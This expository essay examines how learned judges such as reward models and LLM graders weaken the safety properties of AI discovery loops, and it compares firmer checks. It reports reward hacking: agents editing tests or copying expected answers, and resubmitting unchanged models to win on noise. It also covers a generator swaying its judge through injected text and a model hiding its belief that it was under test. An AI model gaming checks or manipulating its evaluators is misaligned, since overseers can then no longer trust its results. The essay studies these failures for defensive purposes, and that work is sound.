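Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated this kind of editing test in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (February 2026). Their method uses only a reward model's inputs and outputs, so it could also audit a judge whose weights a company keeps private.

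The method takes pairs of answers that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature A, such as bold text. It then computes two numbers:

- R(A) = the average of (reward with the feature − reward without it)
- J(A) = the share of pairs in which a reference judge prefers the version with the feature, counting ties as half

A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favors it and the reference judge disfavors it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the reference judge in place of people.

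To find such features, a language model reads sampled answers and their rewards, then suggests features that the high-scoring answers share. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each suggested feature. The method keeps the features that best combine a high R with a low J, asks a model for variations on them, and repeats the process. The audit is therefore also a discovery loop, and its candidates are descriptions of possible flaws. Wang and colleagues tested the remaining features on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies, and removed by hand any that people would find acceptable.

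The search examined Skywork-V2-8B, which led the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2 at the time. It covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases in seven of them. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the reference judge.

One line of search started from spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward. Variations led to doubled words, which lowered it further, and then to extra spacing, which raised it. The search ended at triple spaces between words, which the reward model often favoured in conversational answers. Few people would put this on a checklist of possible biases. Wang and colleagues traced it to a typo in one of the sampled answers.

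A preference for invented details matters more for science. For questions about plausible but made-up events, the search found a possible bias towards unsourced quotations from officials. Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader description by hand to cover specific false details that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the reference judge preferred the invented version in only 16% of pairs.

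A reward score difference of 2.52 means a predicted 93% chance of being preferred, or roughly 440 Elo points, compared with 70 points for the style preference in the tournament example. These figures come from chat answers, and the effect on scientific hypotheses could be smaller. A loop that selected hypotheses with this reward model would still need a separate check for fabricated evidence.

An audit that found no biases would not prove that a judge is safe. The search for biases began with features that appeared in sampled answers, and in a test with planted biases it was most likely to suggest a feature that some answers had and others lacked. Biases also depend on the topic. Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, so an auditor would need to test the judge on candidates from the loop itself. Wang and colleagues studied one family of reward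 models and do not expect to have found every bias.

The method also cannot detect a flaw that the reward model shares with the reference judge, since J(A) would then be above 0.5. An audit that used the same judges as Liu and colleagues would probably have missed the deceptive answers. Wang and colleagues also point out that a generator may never learn to exploit some of the biases the method finds, because it would hardly ever write the kind of text that triggers them.

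The audit still identifies a specific flaw and provides a test that others can repeat. Developers could correct such a flaw in a fixed scorer by changing a line of code. But no single line in a reward model causes the preference for triple spaces, so they have to retrain the model or add a filter, then test again for side effects.

### Looking inside the judge

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, could in principle recover the rule itself, but two leading teams have recently put less weight on that ambition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. That team has shifted from mainly trying to understand networks fully,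 by breaking them into interpretable parts, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason for the change is that written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Lindsey gives two examples. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that the need for tools to inspect a model's internal activity has become more urgent.

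*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tool. One model translates a snapshot of the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a text description. A second model tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text, and training improves both models until the reconstruction is close. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

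An auditor could use the same tool on a judge, taking the snapshot just before the verdict. If the description mentioned a famous laboratory and the written review did not, the auditor would have good reason to repeat the comparison with the laboratory's name removed. The description alone would not be enough, because training rewards text that helps with reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and confirmed their case studies with independent methods.

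Independent confirmation matters because interpretability tools can find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons it made, found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Anyone who claims to have found the part of a judge that detects novelty should therefore run the same analysis on a copy with randomised weights. If the analysis finds a novelty detector there too, the original result is little evidence that the judge has one.

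Some researchers are much more optimistic. Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons in large models are mostly understandable without a second network to untangle them. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important update but not a sign that researchers will soon solve interpretability.

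If Cammarata is right, judges built on open models would be good subjects for this work. Bao and colleagues' reward models, for example, start from a smaller Qwen3 model. But a list of what each neuron responds to would not be enough to explain a verdict. An auditor would also need to know how the neurons combined when the judge evaluated a particular hypothesis, and whether they would combine the same way on unusual candidates from a long search. For now, people can test the rule inside a learned judge and see parts of it, but they cannot read it as they can read the cap set scorer.

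### Getting the same score twice

A fixed scorer gives the same candidate the same score every time. A language model usually samples its output at random, so it can score the same candidate differently on a second run. Turning off sampling removes most of this variation, though small rounding differences between machines can still change the output.

In a discovery loop, the problem is worst for the winning candidates, which matter most, because their scores tend to be lucky. In the earlier example of 1,000 noisy scores, the winner's score would fall by half on average if the same candidate were scored again.

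Averages are easier to reproduce than single scores. If one score has a random error of 1 point, an average of 25 has an error of 0.2, and if two laboratories each take 25 scores from the same judge, their averages will typically differ by less than 0.3. These averages are reproducible in the way opinion polls are, but they require 25 model calls per candidate, and averaging does not reduce bias.

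Updates to the judge can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. Suppose the best candidate in an archive has a score of 7.8, and the company that runs the judge releases a new version that scores candidates half a point higher. A new candidate that the old version would have given 7.4 now gets 7.9 and ranks first. Rescoring the whole archive with the new version makes the comparison fair again, but nobody can check the old scores once the company withdraws the old version. A team can avoid this by using an open model and saving its weights, though that model may be a weaker judge.

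### Tracing the record of a run

Learned judges leave more to read than fixed scorers do, because the archive can hold every review, debate and verdict as well as the programs, their scores and their parent programs. Recent work on loops with fixed scorers suggests how useful a complete record can be and what that usefulness depends on.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected the records of 121 runs by four systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The records include 10,672 different programs, each with its prompt, score and parents. Tracing the best program's ancestry was fairly manageable, since the chain back to the starting program had a median depth of six in mathematics and four in competitive programming.

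The records also showed things that were not visible in the final scores. About 30% of the lines the generators added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. In another test, the researchers took 15 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. For 13 of the 15, the result matched or beat the best program of the entire run, so the later rounds had mostly tuned those settings.

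Some of the apparent progress was overfitting to public tests. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming solutions on private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, the ShinkaEvolve system had improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program during a run, and gave each one to a model ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered about 76% of the original score. These breakthroughs seem to depend a lot on the material accumulated in the prompt and less on one lucky sample.

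These experiments needed a scorer that could be rerun, so the researchers excluded any run without one. With a learned judge, a lower score on replay could mean that the program is worse or just that the judge scored more harshly. If the original model is no longer available, people can still read the record of what happened, but they can't repeat the scoring to test an explanation of it.

Knowing which earlier outputs a result was built from also explains less when a judge writes feedback. A FunSearch program depends on the few programs in its prompt, but a Co-Scientist hypothesis may have two parents and also reflect a summary of reviews of a hundred other hypotheses. A record of only its parents would miss much of what shaped it, so the record has to include complete prompts, as Pelleriti and colleagues' data do.

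Someone also has to read the edits made during a run, and a language model can help. Pelleriti and colleagues used one to label edits by type, with nine types in all, and compared 200 of its answers with labels from people who had not seen those answers. The model and the people gave exactly the same set of labels for 74.5% of the edits. This is a comparatively safe use of a learned judge, because its mistakes distort the analysis of a run but don't affect which programs survive.

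### A target that can move

The cap set scorer defines the target completely, and the target stays the same until someone edits the code. A rubric describes a target in words, such as "new, plausible and testable", but the loop optimizes for whatever the judge approves. During a run, what the judge approves can drift from what the rubric describes, even if nobody changes the rubric.

Feedback is one way the scoring standard can change during a run. Many loops rewrite the generator's prompt as they go, and EvoX, one of the systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, adapts its search strategy during a run. These changes leave the standard fixed as long as they don't affect the scorer. But Co-Scientist also adds its meta-review to the ranking agent's prompt, so earlier verdicts can change the standard for later ones.

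Feedback could gradually make a large change in how a judge weighs its criteria. Suppose a judge starts by giving novelty half of the total weight, and each round of feedback reduces that weight by a tenth of its current value. After ten rounds, novelty would count for about 17% of the total. The summary behind each change might be reasonable, such as a remark that many proposals were too hard to test. The rubric would look the same throughout, but an auditor could detect the drift by having the judge score the same reference candidates at the start and end of a run.

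A candidate can also influence the judge that reads it. The cap set scorer receives a candidate as a list of points, whereas a language model receives it as text alongside its instructions and has to distinguish the text it should obey from the text it should judge. AlphaEvolve's generator exploited this in the three-guards puzzle. A hypothesis could sway the judge more subtly, for example by containing a claim that experts regard its approach as standard. Selection preserves any phrase that happens to sway the judge, so this can occur without any component intending it.

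Feedback lets one hypothesis influence how later proposals are judged. Suppose a hypothesis convinces the reviewer that control experiments are unnecessary for a certain kind of drug. The review is included in the summary, which is added to the judge's next prompt, so the judge may no longer ask for control experiments in any later proposal. With a fixed scorer, a candidate that exploits a loophole raises its own score and passes the trick to its descendants, but it cannot change how other candidates are scored.

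### Budgets and stopping

The budget is the limit least affected by using a model as judge, because the judge has no part in enforcing it. Ordinary code can count model calls, hours or money and end the run at a set limit, however promising the judge finds the latest candidates. Some loops let a model decide when to stop, as Co-Scientist's supervisor does. The budget still holds if that model can only end the run early, but not if it can extend the run past the limit.

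The limit has to cover the judge as well as the generator. A program that counts points uses almost no computation, but a reviewer that searches the literature and writes a debate may use more than the model that wrote the hypothesis. If the code counted only new candidates, a tournament could run for thousands of matches without adding to the count.

With a learned judge, the budget also limits over-optimisation, so a smaller budget may give a better winner. It might not reduce progress much either. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, which used fixed scorers, half of the competitive programming runs had found their best program by about the middle of the budget. For the mathematics runs, the median was about three-quarters of the way through.

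### Whether planning returns through the scorer

The cap set scorer cannot plan, because nothing in it represents the future. A language model can plan, and how much of that ability it needs as a judge depends on the question. It can tell whether a chart has a title just by looking, but to judge which of two drug proposals would lead to a successful trial, it has to predict what would happen if people acted on each. Some PRM scores are also predictions, but only of whether a solution will reach the right answer.

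There is a good argument that a forecasting judge brings planning back. A planner thinks of possible actions, predicts where each would lead and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. In a discovery loop, the generator can supply the actions, the judge the predictions, and a line of ordinary code the choice. The loop then selects the candidate x with the highest

E[V(outcome) | people carry out x],

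where V is the value that the judge's instructions place on an outcome, and E is the average over the outcomes that the judge considers possible. An agent that maximises expected value uses the same formula.

Suppose people ask for ways to get a research result widely cited. The judge forecasts 40 citations for a larger replication, 55 for a clear tutorial and 90 for overstating the result. The loop selects the overstatement, although no component aims to mislead. Planning over outcomes is risky because it creates pressure towards harmful means, and dividing the work among several components doesn't remove that pressure.

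Making forecasts on request doesn't give the judge a standing goal. It doesn't choose the question, and it does nothing to make its forecast come true. Unless the loop gives it a memory, it keeps nothing from one call to the next. When the budget runs out, no part of the system keeps trying to get citations. A person can read the winning proposal and reject it if it depends on exaggeration, which is much harder when an agent has already acted.

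Drexler's report distinguishes systems that optimise their advice for acceptance, which have an incentive to manipulate the client, from systems that optimise for the results expected if the client accepts. The second kind has no such incentive, because more persuasive wording doesn't improve those results. The words "people carry out x" in the formula express this condition. A judge that forecasts results is therefore safer in one respect than one that rates how convincing a hypothesis is, since convincing a judge is a form of acceptance. This advantage depends on forecasts that persuasive writing cannot sway, which language models do not yet produce.

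The argument that the loop plans is right about the loop as a whole, but how much this matters depends on the candidates. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the judge predicted how a code change would affect a test score. A loop built on these forecasts plans about as much as an engineer deciding which experiment to run next. If the candidates are business strategies or public policies, the loop searches through effects on people, and its safety depends on the question, the time horizon and who decides whether to act. If the winning candidates went directly to an agent that carried them out, most of the difference between this loop and a planner would disappear.

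Even a language model judge that gets only narrow questions offers a weaker guarantee than a program does. The cap set scorer cannot think about the consequences of its score, but a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything could do so without being instructed to, and its stated reasons might not mention it. None of the studies of judges described so far reports this behaviour, but none of them searched a judge's internal activity for it.

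Many judges also take small actions, such as the web searches Co-Scientist's reviewer runs. A search changes almost nothing in the world, but a judge that could run code or order a laboratory test would be doing more than scoring. Drexler's functional transparency still works well here, because people can give a judge read-only access to papers and no other tools, and that restriction holds even if nobody understands the judge's weights.

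### Several competing evaluators

Drexler's report also suggests how to use capable systems that people don't fully trust. Several systems with different knowledge and roles compete to propose solutions, while others compete to find flaws in them. The critics keep no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it hard for them to establish cooperation. In a discovery loop, this approach would replace a single judge with several critics, each succeeding by exposing errors the others missed.

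Existing loops mostly lack the protection against collusion that Drexler had in mind. In Co-Scientist's debates, one model writes every speaker's part, so there is no real competition. Its meta-review also gives all the agents a shared memory, contrary to Drexler's condition. Both features may improve the hypotheses, and nothing suggests that the agents collude, but these features remove much of the protection.

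A harder problem is that models with similar training share errors, so critics can miss the same flaw without cooperating. Suppose each of three critics catches 70% of flawed candidates. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 2.7% of flawed candidates, since 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Now suppose that 20% of flawed candidates have flaws that none of the critics can recognise, and that each critic independently catches 87.5% of the rest, which is still 70% overall. All three then miss about 20.2% of flawed candidates, and adding a hundred more critics of the same kind would only reduce this to 20%.

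Iyengar's judges on MATH-500 often missed the same wrong answers, so they look more like the second case. Competition still helps, because a critic with a reason to look for errors may find some that a neutral judge would miss. It works best when the critics have different information or tools. One might have web search, another the raw data, and a third a program that checks the calculations. Three language models that read the same text are likely to add much less.

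### The six properties compared

| Property | With a fixed scorer | With a learned judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable selection rule | The code that people read is the rule that decides | People can read the prompt, rubric and stated reasons, but the weights decide | Weakened for narrow questions, lost for broad ones |
| Reproducible scores | The same candidate always gets the same score | Scores vary with sampling, order and model version, but averages from a saved model are repeatable | Weakened |
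| Traceable record | Programs, scores and parents, which people can replay | More text to read, but a replay needs the original judge | Survives if the loop saves full prompts and the exact model |
| Target stated in advance | The code fixes it for the whole run | The rubric states it, but the loop moves towards whatever the judge approves | Weakened, and lost if feedback can rewrite the judge's standard |
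| Fixed budget and end | Ordinary code enforces it | Ordinary code still enforces it, and must count the judge's own calls | Survives |
| Scorer neither plans nor acts | The program is incapable of either | The judge may forecast consequences or use tools, but has no standing goal by design | Weakened, most of all when candidates are plans that affect people |

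## Ways to tie a learned judge to firmer checks

A loop can keep its learned judge and recover some transparency and boundedness if the judge's verdict isn't final. A model can write a scoring program instead of giving the scores itself. One grader can check another's objections, the loop can put winners through a test that wasn't used in the search, or a judge can look for candidates that cheat a fixed scorer.

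### Scoring programs written by a model

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems where the real test is slow. Simulating one traffic-control design on a large data-centre network takes 11 to 27 hours, and testing a fast-charging plan on physical batteries takes about four days. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's check for matrix multiplication takes less than a millisecond. The usual remedy is a fast predictor trained on a few real results, but the search finds candidates that the predictor scores too highly. In one fluorescent-protein example, the predictor's scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

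Janus keeps updating its predictors, which are Python programs that a language model writes:

1. The model writes candidates and, separately, evaluators that predict the real score. An evaluator can contain equations and thresholds based on what the model knows about the field.
2. Janus fits each evaluator's adjustable numbers to the real results so far, and favours evaluators that rank the best known candidates near the top.
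3. Several evaluators score each new candidate. Those that have recently chosen well among similar candidates get more weight.
4. Janus sends candidates to the real test if they have high predicted scores, uncertain scores or unfamiliar code. Only candidates that pass can become parents.
5. The new results go back to step 2.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a loop that sends every candidate to the real test. They counted how many real tests each method needed to reach 99% of that loop's final improvement. In all five tasks, the real test was itself a detailed simulation.

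| Task | Tests without evaluators | Tests with Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Splitting light by wavelength | 48 | 40 |
| Chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Deliveries of perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving in real tests was 59.1%. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens (the units of text that models process) per real test, because the model also writes evaluators. On the battery task, running fewer tests roughly offset this, at about 640,000 tokens in total against 600,000. On the wavelength task, Janus used nearly four times as many tokens to save eight tests, which is worthwhile only if each test is expensive. Having a language model score every candidate directly took about eight times as many tokens per test as Janus and gave less improvement over the budget on all five tasks.

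The real test fixes the target and decides which candidates survive, so those parts of the safety argument hold as they do with a fixed scorer. The evaluators are also code that people can read and rerun, and they have no goals of their own. But Janus refits and reweights them throughout the run, so anyone reproducing an early screening decision needs a copy of the evaluators and weights from that moment. Liu and colleagues describe what the evolved evaluators measure, such as peak battery temperature, but don't print the code or give its length.

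### Whether people can understand the code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of expert behaviour to work out a reward function, a program that scores how well an agent is doing. A language model reads situations that experts reached and others that they did not, and writes programs meant to score the expert ones higher. An evolutionary search keeps the programs that best separate the two groups and gives the model the cases they got wrong. In some experiments, an agent then trains on the best program, and its behaviour supplies new counterexamples. The paper prints its reward programs.

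On 20 maze tasks, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for the programs to separate the two groups perfectly on unseen examples. Agents trained on these programs usually did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. One exception was a task that required opening the door that matches a key's colour, where agents succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% under the true reward. Perfect separation on test examples therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward. For simulated robots, recovering each reward took about 2,000 model calls.

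The printed program that checks whether an agent has set a phone timer is more than 200 lines long, compared with five for the cap set scorer, but a programmer can still read it and find faults. According to a comment in the code, entering the right digits counts as success "even if not started yet". The program also searches all the text on the screen for a phrase such as "5 minutes 0 seconds" and gives full reward for a match, whichever tab is open. An agent might earn the reward by making that phrase appear somewhere else. A programmer could fix both faults by changing a few lines, but a neural network with the same faults would have no such lines to change.

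Code of this length restores a rule that people can read if they take the time, along with reproducible scores and a scorer that cannot plan. It doesn't fully restore a target stated in advance, because GRACE infers the target from demonstrations, and people must read the program to learn what it inferred. In the two-door maze, for example, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors.

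Sapora and colleagues also say that code handles images and other complex inputs poorly. Their method did worse than neural rewards on the most complex robot. The taste that reward models learn from scientists' ratings would probably be even harder to write as code.

### Graders that check other graders

No short program can grade written proofs either. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list a proof's errors and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. A grader trained only to match experts' scores could give a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that don't exist, so the team trained a second grader to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. With its feedback, the quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second grader also measured that quality. The accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

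The second grader helps with training and labelling new proofs. When the finished system answers a question, it relies on repeated grading instead. One model writes 64 proofs and grades each 64 times. In each round, the loop takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its gradings, preferring those that report errors. The model writes a revised proof for each pair. The loop ends when a proof passes all 64 gradings, or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also gets 64 gradings, a full run needs over 500,000 gradings for one problem.

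Repeated grading catches errors that the grader notices only occasionally. If each grading has an independent 10% chance of spotting a flaw, the flawed proof passes all 64 gradings only about once in 850 attempts. If the chance is 1%, it passes about half the time, and if the grader can't recognise the flaw, it always passes. Requiring a proof to pass all 64 gradings also rejects good proofs. If each grading wrongly faults a correct proof 2% of the time, that proof has only a 27% chance of passing.

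Human experts graded the system's highest-scoring proofs. They judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. These results show that a model can select good proofs for competition problems, which people already know how to solve.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar approach to research problems. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical language, a verifier looks for errors, and a third part revises the solution. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a critical flaw sends the problem back to the generator for a new solution. The loop continues until the verifier accepts a solution or the system reaches a limit on model calls. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Aletheia, working on its own, solved four of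 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions to First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that systems of this kind can miss subtle gaps, especially when they evaluate their own long proofs. *QED*, a system for open problems, therefore uses separate agents to write and check proofs. *QED* (2026) reports that its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs and that experts agreed with all 17. This is encouraging, but with so few proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16%. The result also does not show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

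Grading a proof more times makes the average score easier to reproduce, and the written objections add to the record, where a mathematician can check each one against the proof. Which errors count still depends on the models' weights, so adding a second model as grader does not restore a rule that people can read.

### Lean as the final check

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Correct proofs always pass, and how convincing a proof sounds has no effect on the result.

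A loop can use a model to search for a proof in ordinary language and then use Lean to decide whether the proof is correct. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a generator revises a written proof until a verification agent accepts it. Another agent then translates the proof into Lean and fills in any gaps. Some people also formalise a loop's proofs after it has finished. Asher (2026), in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, reports that Kevin Barreto formalised one of Aletheia's Erdős proofs.

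Formalising can take a lot of work, but AI has made it much more practical. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini wrote a proof and Anthropic's Claude Code helped turn it into 10,000 lines of Lean. According to Aarhus University, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 formalised Erdős problems at a typical cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, each solution cost about $12,000. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean certificates.

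People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone defines a cap set in Lean as a list of points instead of a set. Lean would correctly certify the list that the five-line scorer wrongly accepted, in which each point appears twice, and checking the proof would not reveal the mistake.

The statement is usually much shorter than the proof. A mathematician who trusts the kernel can skip most of a 10,000-line proof and read the final theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. A language model could help by translating the statement back into ordinary language, but its translation would need checking too.

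Lean restores every property of a scorer that the safety argument depends on, provided the formal statement is right. People know the rule, can repeat the check and can trace every step. The statement fixes the target, and the kernel neither plans nor acts. But Lean can't test whether a theorem is interesting or whether a drug works.

### Testing winners on something the search never saw

When no exact check exists, a loop can still test its winners with a held-out check. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study in which AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models.

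Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent proposed a method in writing before seeing any result. A monitor then checked the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The agents shared their findings and repeated this process for up to 48 hours. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, model calls for a full run would cost up to about $960, excluding training.

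Several of the checks used language models themselves:

| Check | What it decided | What did the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks | Ranking of methods | Rules or a language model, depending on the benchmark |
| Capability tests | Whether a method was eligible | Rules |
| Code monitor | Whether a method could run | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Held-out benchmark | Which leading method went to the audit | Rules or a language model, depending on the benchmark |
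| Petri audit | Nothing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Review for cheating | Which runs to exclude | Language models, with Claude Opus 4.8 confirming each case |

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Each was selected from an average of about 150 noisy results, so those figures are somewhat inflated. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

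The Petri audit was the only check that played no part in choosing the winners. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a new scenario to provoke the behaviour, talks to the model for up to five turns and grades the conversation. The winning methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. This is good evidence that the methods did more than fit the benchmarks, because the audit used different scenarios and a different format. But the audit still relied on a learned judge, so it could miss problems that Sonnet 4.6 fails to recognise.

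Rules can also leave gaps. The capability tests excluded a method only if a score fell by clearly more than chance would explain, which in practice meant 11 to 13 points. All ten winners passed, although their instruction-following scores all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

The review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 of them, an agent deliberately selected on noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three of its ranking. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

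A held-out check tests whether selection by the original judge achieved what people wanted, but it doesn't make that judge readable. Other parts of this system support the safety argument more directly. The written descriptions and saved code make the record traceable, the 48-hour limit ends the run, and the operating system stops agents from reading the held-out data.

The check works only while the search doesn't optimise for it. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its score on the Petri audit. The best result closed 65% of the safety gap, close to the 72% that the released model closed. Because the search optimised for Petri, confirming the gain would take a different audit.

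### A judge that guards a fixed scorer

A judge can also strengthen a loop that already has a fixed scorer. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and made it easy to cheat. The agents could read and edit the test file, so they could copy the expected answers into their programs or change the tests. The team hid up to 30% of the tests and asked language models to classify each final program as cheating, a shortcut or an honest attempt. People reviewed the suspicious cases.

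On problems with clear rules, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors across the programs written by two of the agents. GPT-5 raised one false alarm, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. All the judges did worse on nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, and what counted as cheating was often debatable.

Hidden tests added little. Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these had cheated, three used shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other programs passed every visible and hidden test using a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. A judge can recognise such a shortcut by reading the code, but a test reveals it only if it includes an input on which the shortcut fails.

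The sample contained only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, about four of them on the unambiguous problems, so the best judges' perfect record is weak evidence about rare failures. People also didn't review every program the judges passed. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with larger programs, and that hidden tests resist prompt injection better than judges do.

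Still, this is evidence that a learned judge can make a loop safer. The fixed scorer remains readable and reproducible, and the judge can only remove candidates. If the judge misses a cheat, the result is no worse than with the scorer alone. If it wrongly rejects a valid candidate, a person can read the program and restore it. But these agents had no reason to fool the judge. In a long search, cheating programs that the judge misses would survive and become parents, so people would need to keep checking a sample of the programs it passes.

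### Passing 50 of 1,000 candidates to an exact check

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 candidates but can run an exact check on only 50, so it checks the judge's top 50. The numbers below are invented and assume that 20 of the 1,000 candidates are good.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good candidates | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Bad candidates | 38 | 942 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

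The exact check accepts the 12 good candidates and rejects the 38 that the judge wrongly approved. Checking 50 random candidates would have found one good candidate on average. The judge therefore makes the search about 12 times as productive, while the exact check still determines what counts as a success.

The eight good candidates that the judge rejected never reach the check. The record shows 12 confirmed discoveries and no false ones, and it would look the same if the judge had rejected 80 good candidates. Co-Scientist's leukaemia tests had the same gap, since nobody tested the low-ranked drugs. If the judge scores unfamiliar ideas low, the good candidates it rejects may also be the most original ones.

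People can measure this loss by running the exact check on a random sample of rejected candidates. This takes many checks because only 8 of the 950 are good. A sample of 50 would miss all eight about 65% of the time, and finding at least one with 95% probability would take about 300 checks. But even five random checks per run add up to a useful estimate over several runs.

The loop can also choose a varied group for its 50 places, as maximin search does with partial solutions, so that one mistaken preference is less likely to exclude every good candidate. Janus regularly sends new candidates to the real test without ranking them, in case every evaluator is wrong about the same kind of program.
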